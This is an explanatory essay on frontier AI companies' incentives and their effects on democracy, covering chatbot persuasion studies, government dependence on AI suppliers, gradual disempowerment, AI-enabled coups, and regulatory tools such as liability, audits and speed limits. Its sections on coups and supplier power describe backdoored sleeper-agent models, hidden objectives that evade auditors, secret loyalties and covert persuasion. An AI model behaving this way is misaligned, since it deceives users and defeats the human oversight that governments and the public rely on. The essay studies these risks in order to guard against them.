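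In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's worries are genuine but says Amodei supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage. Audits are a fair example, because Anthropic would already have evaluators while some rivals would have to start from nothing. Limits on open weights would also help Anthropic, since it sells access to closed models. Many of Amodei's online critics suspect that this is his real aim.

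Karpf's charge is too broad, however. Amodei says that Anthropic pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in five other states. He also wants a compulsory wait before new models help with research, which would hurt Anthropic more than most companies because Claude already does so much of its research. But a wait that applied to every leading company would hurt Anthropic much less than waiting alone, so supporting one is weaker evidence against Karpf's charge than a unilateral delay would be.

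Comparing a company's public and private requests is more revealing. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. A month later Time published documents showing that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. OpenAI could have believed that future models should be licensed and that the European rules were wrong for existing ones. Still, it asked for strict rules in the US, where none were close to passing, and for lighter rules in Europe, where a law was nearly finished.

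A company that supports a rule for the public's sake should accept changes that remove its own advantage, such as an exemption for small rivals, and should keep supporting the rule once it becomes expensive. The same standard applies to companies and investors who oppose state laws. Leading the Future's claim that it wants one national rulebook would be more credible if the group spent as much on passing a strict federal law as it did on defeating Alex Bores.

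## What could this do to democracy and long-term stability?

Lobbying is only one way for AI companies to affect democracy. Their models could sway citizens directly, governments could come to depend on them, and AI could make ordinary people's work and consent less necessary to those in power. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

| Path to harm | Observed | Shown in experiments | Forecast |
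|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over citizens | AI-made campaign advertisements; a chatbot pushing a political claim | Large effects from one persuasive conversation, small ones from occasional hints | Persuasion that decides elections |
| Government dependence on a few suppliers | Suppliers refusing or withdrawing services | Hidden aims that ordinary users of a model fail to find | A supplier secretly steering a government |
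| Less need for human work | Fewer jobs for some young workers, with the cause in dispute | None at the scale of a whole society | Citizens losing their bargaining power |
| Seizure of power by a small group | No case that relied on advanced AI | Hidden behaviour that survives safety training | A coup that needs few human helpers |

### How persuasive is a chatbot?

A developer might want to sway its users to win lighter regulation, please a government or promote its owner's opinions. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Users noticed at once because the change was clumsy, but a subtler one might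 have lasted much longer.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

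Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to use plenty of facts raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it personal information about the user added less than one point. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer's training choices can therefore affect persuasion more than the size of its model, and outsiders rarely see those choices.

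About 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs short of true ones. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help models persuade people, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive.

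Conversations with AI can also change voters' views of candidates. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models moved American opponents of a candidate toward that candidate by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and Canadian and Polish opponents by about 10. The American effect was small but larger than that of typical video advertisements. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding that aim.

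People may also act on what a chatbot tells them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, so a campaign might gain more by using chatbots to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents.

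### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these experiments paid people to have political conversations, which few chatbot users choose to have. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

To see what a company could do under these conditions, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support, which was too little to distinguish from zero on that measure. A single openly persuasive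 conversation moved opinion about ten times as far, or 21 percentage points.

The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. When the subject came up, it occupied a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

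Velez and colleagues also see a commercial deterrent, because people who used the persuasive chatbot were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. That deterrent looks weak so far, since they sent about as many messages as other participants and trusted the chatbot just as much. Public exposure might do more damage. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) showed in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that people find a model less convincing when they think it is politically biased.

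Even a 1-point effect could matter in a close election. If 40% of voters used the same chatbot and it switched 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.8 points, close to the roughly 0.9 points by which Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024. The real effect might be smaller, because voters are probably more attached to a candidate than to an opinion on basic income. It might also be larger, because the experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a developer could also train its model to persuade. Outsiders could catch a crude attempt by regularly asking each chatbot the same political questions and comparing the answers.

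The same abilities can help democracy. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Google DeepMind researchers built a system that reads a group's opinions on a divisive question and drafts a statement the members can agree on. In a 2024 article in *Science*, they reported that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* offers a cheaper approach, instructions that turn an ordinary chatbot into a guide to the candidates. The paper acknowledges that such guides can still invent facts or favor one side.

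### AI-made campaign advertisements

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a Poynter count cited in Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads. Total spending on political ads had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the AI share was under 3%.

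The $187 million includes spending by campaigns that used AI only to replace stock footage of things like handshakes, so it does not measure deception. Others went much further. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented speech about God and gender. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of the 220 videos identified by 11 October did not disclose their use of AI.

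According to Dale Leal (2026) in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, no federal law regulates AI in political advertising, and its effect on voters was still unknown in late October. The political scientist Travis Ridout told Rogelberg that voters who can't tell what is real may stop believing anything, which would also protect politicians from true accusations.

These advertisements are weak evidence about AI developers' incentives. Campaigns commission them, and most of the money goes to the television stations and websites that run them. A developer that refused political work would lose little revenue, but campaigns could easily switch to another supplier.

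### What a supplier can refuse, alter or see

A government that relies on a few AI companies gives them some power over its decisions, even if none of them wants it.

A company can refuse to supply a military with its technology. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to switch on SpaceX's Starlink internet service around Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. No electorate had a say in either decision, though many people would approve of one and not the other.

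A supplier can also change what its model does, sometimes without telling anyone. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers to people who seemed to be using them to train competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. A company can do the same to a government ministry, though this policy was not aimed at governments. A government can protect itself by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but the copy will be out of date within months.

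How much a supplier can see depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's computers, officials' questions may reveal which companies they are investigating or what they plan to announce. Contracts and encryption can hide this information from the supplier, but they also hide abuse. Microsoft said it had investigated the Israeli unit using Microsoft's own business records, without reading the customer's data. Without the *Guardian*'s report, Microsoft might not have known what to look for.

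There is no public case of a frontier developer secretly steering a government's decisions through its model, but an Anthropic experiment suggests that such steering could be hard to detect. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which had only a customer's access to the model, failed. A government that rents a model over the internet usually has the same limited access.

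Buying from several suppliers addresses much of this. A government can compare their answers, and no single supplier can dictate terms to it. In 2025 the Pentagon also signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it had alternatives when it fell out with Anthropic.

But competition also makes it harder for suppliers to stop a government from abusing its power. Suppose each of four suppliers has an 80% chance of refusing an unlawful surveillance request, regardless of what the others do. The government needs just one to agree, and the chance that all four refuse is 41%. A company's own limits on surveillance therefore protect citizens much better if its competitors have the same limits or the law requires them.

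A large customer can also influence the answers other users get from a model. A July 2025 executive order required US agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A developer could make a separate version for the government, but it may be cheaper to adjust a single model that the government and the public both use.

### If states and firms need fewer workers

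People could lose power without anyone trying to take it from them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this process "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper of that name. Ovadya and colleagues cite the paper as a reason for more democratic control of AI. The paper's argument has four main premises.

- Governments and firms serve ordinary people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation.
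- AI will be able to do most of that work more cheaply.
- Competition will push firms and states to replace people, even if their leaders would rather not.
- Votes, laws and savings will not make up for the loss, because people who have lost economic power will struggle to defend them.

If all four are true, institutions will gradually stop responding to most people. Developers have a strong incentive to build AI that contributes to this, because businesses will pay far more for AI that replaces an employee than for AI that helps the employee with minor tasks.

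Governments depend heavily on taxes from workers. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of federal revenue. Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government has another source of money. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries rich in oil tended to be less democratic, perhaps because their rulers could keep taxes low and buy off opponents. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and in 2011 reported no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. Government income that doesn't depend on citizens may therefore endanger democracy mainly where institutions are already weak.

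The evidence that AI is replacing workers is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs after late 2022. Older workers in the same jobs were largely unaffected. Higher interest rates and over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic may explain part of the fall. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale found no broad disruption of the American labour market almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

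These studies can't show what will happen next, because their data predate the AI agents of 2026, which can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. Employment is also an indirect measure of bargaining power. A long fall in the share of national income paid as wages, or in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, would be stronger evidence for gradual disempowerment.

Competition may also replace people more slowly than the argument assumes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and keep improving fast. But they expect its effects to arrive only as quickly as people and organisations can change, which leaves time to reform institutions and make society more resilient. A hospital, for example, can't hand diagnosis to a new model until its doctors, insurers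 and regulators have agreed who is liable for mistakes. Their argument is weaker for AI companies, since Claude came to lead a substantial part of Anthropic's research within months. Slow change can also still lead to gradual disempowerment, and it gives people time to respond only if they notice what they are losing.

The premise about votes is the most doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. People without jobs could protect themselves the same way, for instance by electing a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the money. However, pensioners' votes count because officials hold the elections and soldiers accept the results. If machines under one person's control replaced those officials and soldiers, whether anyone's vote counted would depend on that person.

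### Could a small group seize power?

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens blocked the way, many soldiers held back, and within three hours 190 members had voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited that vote to the citizens' resistance and the soldiers' half-hearted obedience.

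Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for obedient soldiers in a coup. They describe three dangers from AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Leaders could replace staff who might refuse an order with AI that is loyal only to them. Someone could give an AI system a secret loyalty that survives when the government or the army adopts it. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

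Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson described three routes to a coup. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the state, a private group could build its own automated force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

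Ordinary commercial aims could give a company's leaders some of the means to seize power. A company that automated its research first might pull far ahead of everyone else, and it would have business reasons to keep the details secret. Founders who control shareholder votes also face fewer objections from inside the company. Leaders could gain these advantages without planning a coup, but if one of them later wanted power, much of the preparation would already be done.

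For such a coup to succeed, at least three conditions would have to hold at once.

1. AI could replace most of the people whose help the plotters would otherwise need, including people who use physical force.
2. The plotters could direct the AI without anyone else seeing or stopping it.
3. Rival companies and other governments had nothing comparable, or reacted too late.

AI has come closest to meeting the first condition in hacking. It is much further from replacing an army, because that would take large numbers of armed machines, and the factories and shipments involved are hard to hide.

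The second condition has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This behaviour is far simpler than loyalty to a person, and the researchers trained it deliberately. But if a company's models train their successors, fewer employees may be able to notice a hidden loyalty.

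The third condition looks least likely at present, because rivals usually catch up within months. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos* predicts that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model will spread to competitors and eventually to open models. That would make it harder for one group to keep an advantage, but the essay points out that it would also let smaller groups carry out serious attacks. Cutting off a capital's electricity on election day would not give hackers control of the country, but it might help someone who already commanded troops.

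Existing checks would probably defeat a slow or clumsy attempt, because courts, legislatures, regional governments and a free press would each have to fail or give way for it to succeed. Boese and colleagues found that democracies with strong courts are more resilient, but their evidence comes from declines that mostly took years. A court that needs weeks to hear a case would be little help against a coup that took days. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an AI-enabled coup is, but the argument is still useful because the conditions it depends on are specific enough for outsiders to watch.

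### Fewer developers or more?

Having fewer companies build frontier AI serves the public's interest in safety but works against its interest in democracy. Fewer developers are easier to supervise, and in most of the theories of racing they have less reason to hurry. But each one has more power, and a government that falls out with one has fewer alternatives.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers concentration an advantage for regulators, who could focus on the 5 to 10 largest companies. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use nuclear goods that countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield's most ambitious proposal is for the United States and its allies to train frontier models in one joint project with private companies. This could end the race among its members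 but would also create the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. The danger would depend on whether several governments could each see what the project was doing and stop it.

Konwinski replies that a handful of private companies already decide who may work on frontier AI and which research they may do, and that good intentions do not replace accountability. Konwinski wants a publicly supported research centre with enough computing power to study the most advanced AI in the open, because outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss. Konwinski accepts that the centre could not match the largest companies' budgets. The centre would therefore serve more as a check on those companies than as a replacement for them, and might not speed up the race much.

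The best number of developers depends on the harm. Having many developers is most dangerous when a single user could cause a disaster, for instance by getting help to make a biological weapon. For political persuasion, a single dominant chatbot is more worrying than ten that disagree. Limiting the number of frontier companies would not stop others from obtaining persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by generating at least 12 replies each time and using a version of GPT-4o to choose the one most likely to persuade, so the method still depended on a larger model.

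A made-up example shows how the two dangers trade off. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe by accident. A lone developer also has a 10% chance of abusing its power, and each additional developer halves that chance. Simply adding the risks gives 11% for one developer, about 5% for four and 10% for ten, and the total is lowest with four. The best number would rise to seven if each developer's accident risk were only 0.1%, and it would fall if newcomers made everyone race harder.

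Nobody knows what the risks are, but they depend on who can check the companies' decisions as well as on how many companies there are. Two companies whose founders answer to nobody may be more dangerous than one whose decisions a court, a legislature and several rival governments can all inspect and reverse.

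## What would bring the companies' interests closer to the public's?

In the earlier example of two companies with finished models, each earned $2 billion more by skipping three months of testing, whatever the other did. A government could reduce that gain, expose a company that skips the testing, stop both companies from skipping it, or give the decision to someone who doesn't share in the gain.

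### One release under different rules

Suppose an early release also has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $30 billion, and that testing would prevent the accident. The expected harm is $3 billion, more than company A gains, so the public would want it to test.

If A had to pay for all the harm, releasing now would leave it $1 billion worse off than testing, so it would test even if its rival didn't. But A would do this only if it expected to pay at least $20 billion after an accident. If it would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, its expected bill would be only $1 billion, and it would still release now.

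An auditor who can only inform the public may have less effect. Suppose the auditor reports that A skipped the tests, and cautious customers take $1.5 billion of business elsewhere. A still gains $0.5 billion by releasing. An auditor with the power to block the release would stop A, but if that power covered only A, the rival could release alone and A would earn $2 billion.

If a rule made both companies wait three months, each would earn $6 billion instead of the $4 billion they earn when both rush. Company A therefore has reason to welcome the rule, provided its rival obeys. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed $4 billion to outweigh the $2 billion gain from breaking the rule.

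| Rule | A's gain from releasing now | A's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | Release |
| Liability, but A can pay only $10 billion | $1 billion | Release |
| Liability for the full $30 billion | −$1 billion | Test |
| Published audit that costs A $1.5 billion in sales | $0.5 billion | Release |
| Wait for both companies, with a $5 billion penalty and a 50% chance of detection | −$0.5 billion | Test |

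### Making companies pay for harm

If a company is liable for the harm its models cause, officials don't have to know which precaution is best. The company knows its models better than outsiders do, and it can look for the cheapest way to avoid a lawsuit.

Some of the best evidence that liability changes behaviour comes from driving. Several American states adopted "no-fault" laws, which limit drivers' liability for injuring others. Using almost three decades of data, the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that this reduction in liability raised road deaths by about 6%.

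American victims usually have to prove that a company was careless or sold a defective product, and that this caused their injury. A new European directive makes some cases easier to prove. For products sold after 9 December 2026, it treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable without having been careless. A court may also presume a defect or its link to the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive covers harm such as injuries, damaged property and lost data, so nobody can use it to claim compensation for a weakened democracy.

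A company may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Anthropic's cash, available credit and listing proceeds came to about $228 billion, little more than 1% of the $20 trillion disaster in the earlier example. Compulsory insurance is one answer, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes two opposing effects. A company whose insurer will pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. But the insurer has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for risky conduct and refuse to cover reckless companies. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

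Trout sees the most potential for this in catastrophic accidents that injure people other than customers, because the market already punishes many ordinary product faults. Frontier AI developers are also racing for market share and, in Trout's view, have overconfident founders, so insurers have plenty of carelessness to correct. But insurers must be able to recognise it. An insurer that could would add $3 billion to A's premium for an untested model, so A would test the model first. If the premium were the same either way, A would release the model without testing it.

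Critics of this approach have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout therefore wants the law to require a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers would own together. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to watch them. The law would also stop a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could profit from such a law, although the company did not fund the article.

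Insurance has a mixed safety record in other industries. Cohen and Dehejia found that insuring more drivers increased road deaths, which suggests that moral hazard outweighed any safety benefit. Nuclear insurance is closer to Trout's proposal. American operators own a mutual insurer that has tied premiums partly to plants' safety ratings, though severe accidents are too rare to show how much this helped.

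Nuclear power also shows that insurance may cover only a fraction of the damage from a disaster. American operators' insurance and shared contributions would cover about $16 billion after an accident, and Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage beyond that. Japan has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. Cover for AI is much smaller. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks.

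The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award extra damages after smaller accidents that might have been far worse. If escaped AI agents did $10 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion, the company would owe another $1 billion. This would give companies a strong reason to prevent near misses. But courts would find it difficult to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance, as would insurers setting premiums.

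*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes reducing developers' liability in exchange for oversight. Developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. Those that met a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competing certifiers could adapt to new technology faster than a single regulator, but they could also try to attract developers by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but a weak certificate would still be worse than none, because it would remove the company's liability without making the company more careful.

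Amodei takes the opposite view in the November essay that Mowshowitz quotes. He wants regulation to add to existing liability and says that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Having both is safer while nobody knows how good the certifiers would be.

### Who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

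Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, raises a similar problem with embedded evaluators. Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the company they evaluate. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company's success. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts. Karpf thinks bank supervisors can resist such pressure better because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines.

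METR contradicted Anthropic within weeks, which shows that an embedded evaluator can keep some independence. But Anthropic had invited METR in and could decline to renew the arrangement. The remedy, following Gujarat, is for every developer to pay into a common fund and for a public body to choose who inspects whom. Evaluators would also need the right to publish their conclusions and to say when a company had removed something, even if the details must stay secret.

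### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the industry's computing power, did not sign.

The accord has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and leaves room for federal legislation later. It originally contained no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

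| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether it has complied |

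The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and there is no penalty for missing a date. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as instructions for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

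The case for the accord is speed, since Congress might need years to pass a law, whereas six companies accepted dates within about two months. The vice president defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Existing law also gives the promises a little force. A company that falsely claimed to have met them could face lawsuits from investors or action by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims. But a company that openly left the accord would probably break no law.

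### Amodei's five principles

A rule that applies to the whole industry removes a company's fear that being careful will make it lose to less careful competitors. Amodei set out five principles for such a law on 30 November 2026 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
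2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement.
5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

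The second principle is a form of licensing, because a company could not go ahead if the government objected. Drug regulation shows the possible benefits and drawbacks of licensing. In 1960 and 1961 an American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Congress then tightened the rules, and the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new medicines introduced each year fell by more than half. Some of the missing drugs were probably useless, but others might have saved lives.

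A government could also use a licence to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after the withdrawal of its models in June, and Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A published standard and a quick appeal to a court would help companies while still letting the government act first in an emergency.

### Can a law limit speed?

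Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests that companies wait before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, but he recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep investors happy and keep up with competitors. A law would reduce that pressure, since rivals would have to wait too.

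How much progress a company loses during a waiting period depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If the model would make research 10% faster, a 90-day wait loses the company about nine days of progress at the old pace. If it would double the speed, the company loses 90 days. The rule therefore slows companies most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when the public most needs the time. But a company could avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "significantly greater". To prevent this, regulators would have to measure the total improvement since the last wait.

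Opponents will say that a limit lets China catch up. In reply, Amodei proposes combining the limit with stronger export controls on chips, a ban on Chinese access to data centres abroad, better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). These measures might preserve an American lead, but they would not slow Chinese developers that already have enough chips. Amodei also wants to co-operate with China on safety, and in a footnote to his essay he praises a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

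The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited gases that damage the ozone layer, is a somewhat encouraging precedent. DuPont, the largest maker of these gases, had resisted American rules that its foreign competitors could ignore, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. It did so partly because it expected to sell substitutes for the gases, and the limits worked because they made restraint more compatible with profit. The precedent applies less well to AI companies, which have no comparable substitute to sell.

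European law already contains part of what Amodei wants. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models or appoint experts to do so, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $68 billion, which was Anthropic's annualized rate in the third quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That only equals company A's gain from releasing early, so the threat of losing its European customers would deter A more than the fine.

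| | White House Accord | EU AI Act | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An auditor the company hires | The Commission or experts it appoints | Government agencies or organisations they license, and embedded evaluators |
| Who outside the company can stop a model | Nobody | The Commission, within the EU | The government, including during training and internal use |
| Limit on speed | None | None | Waiting periods and an industry-wide limit |

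The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore has less power over a model that a company uses only to build the next one, which is the case that worries Amodei most.

In the United States, Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected them to try to regulate AI and Trump to veto any law they passed. Congress could override a veto only with two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might co-operate after seeing the consequences of inaction.

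### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. They argue that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say slowing down would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

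The companies have a reasonable antitrust defence, because supporting an idea on social media falls well short of agreeing on how fast to develop AI. But if they did agree, safety might not excuse them. In 1978 an engineers' association told the US Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court ruled that believing competition to be harmful was no defence for suppressing it.

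The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law therefore allows a company to slow down alone, which is the most expensive option for that company, or to seek regulation, which takes the longest, but it makes a private agreement between companies legally risky.

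Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the administration called "moat-digging". The suspicion is fair, since leading companies that agree to slow down could also agree to keep prices high or newcomers out. A narrower exemption could cover only published safety measures, admit smaller developers on equal terms and expire after a year or two. Amodei has suggested that the government could enable talks between the companies without taking part. Even sharing safety research can raise antitrust problems, so Ball proposes that a government or private body pass the information between companies.

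### Giving someone else the power to say no

Whatever rule applies, someone has to decide that a particular model must wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company to state publicly who inside and outside the company can stop a model, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer would name a person and a date and include a number that others could verify. They also want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it.

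Before an important decision, a company would record the evidence, the objections and the name of the person responsible. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary that protected the objectors' identities. The company could start publishing these summaries immediately without slowing down or revealing its capabilities. A later contract could give the supervisor power to stop a model, and a law could make the arrangement permanent.

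Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms, such as the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This shows that starting with a single rule can work, but not how often it does, because rules that failed are less likely to be remembered.

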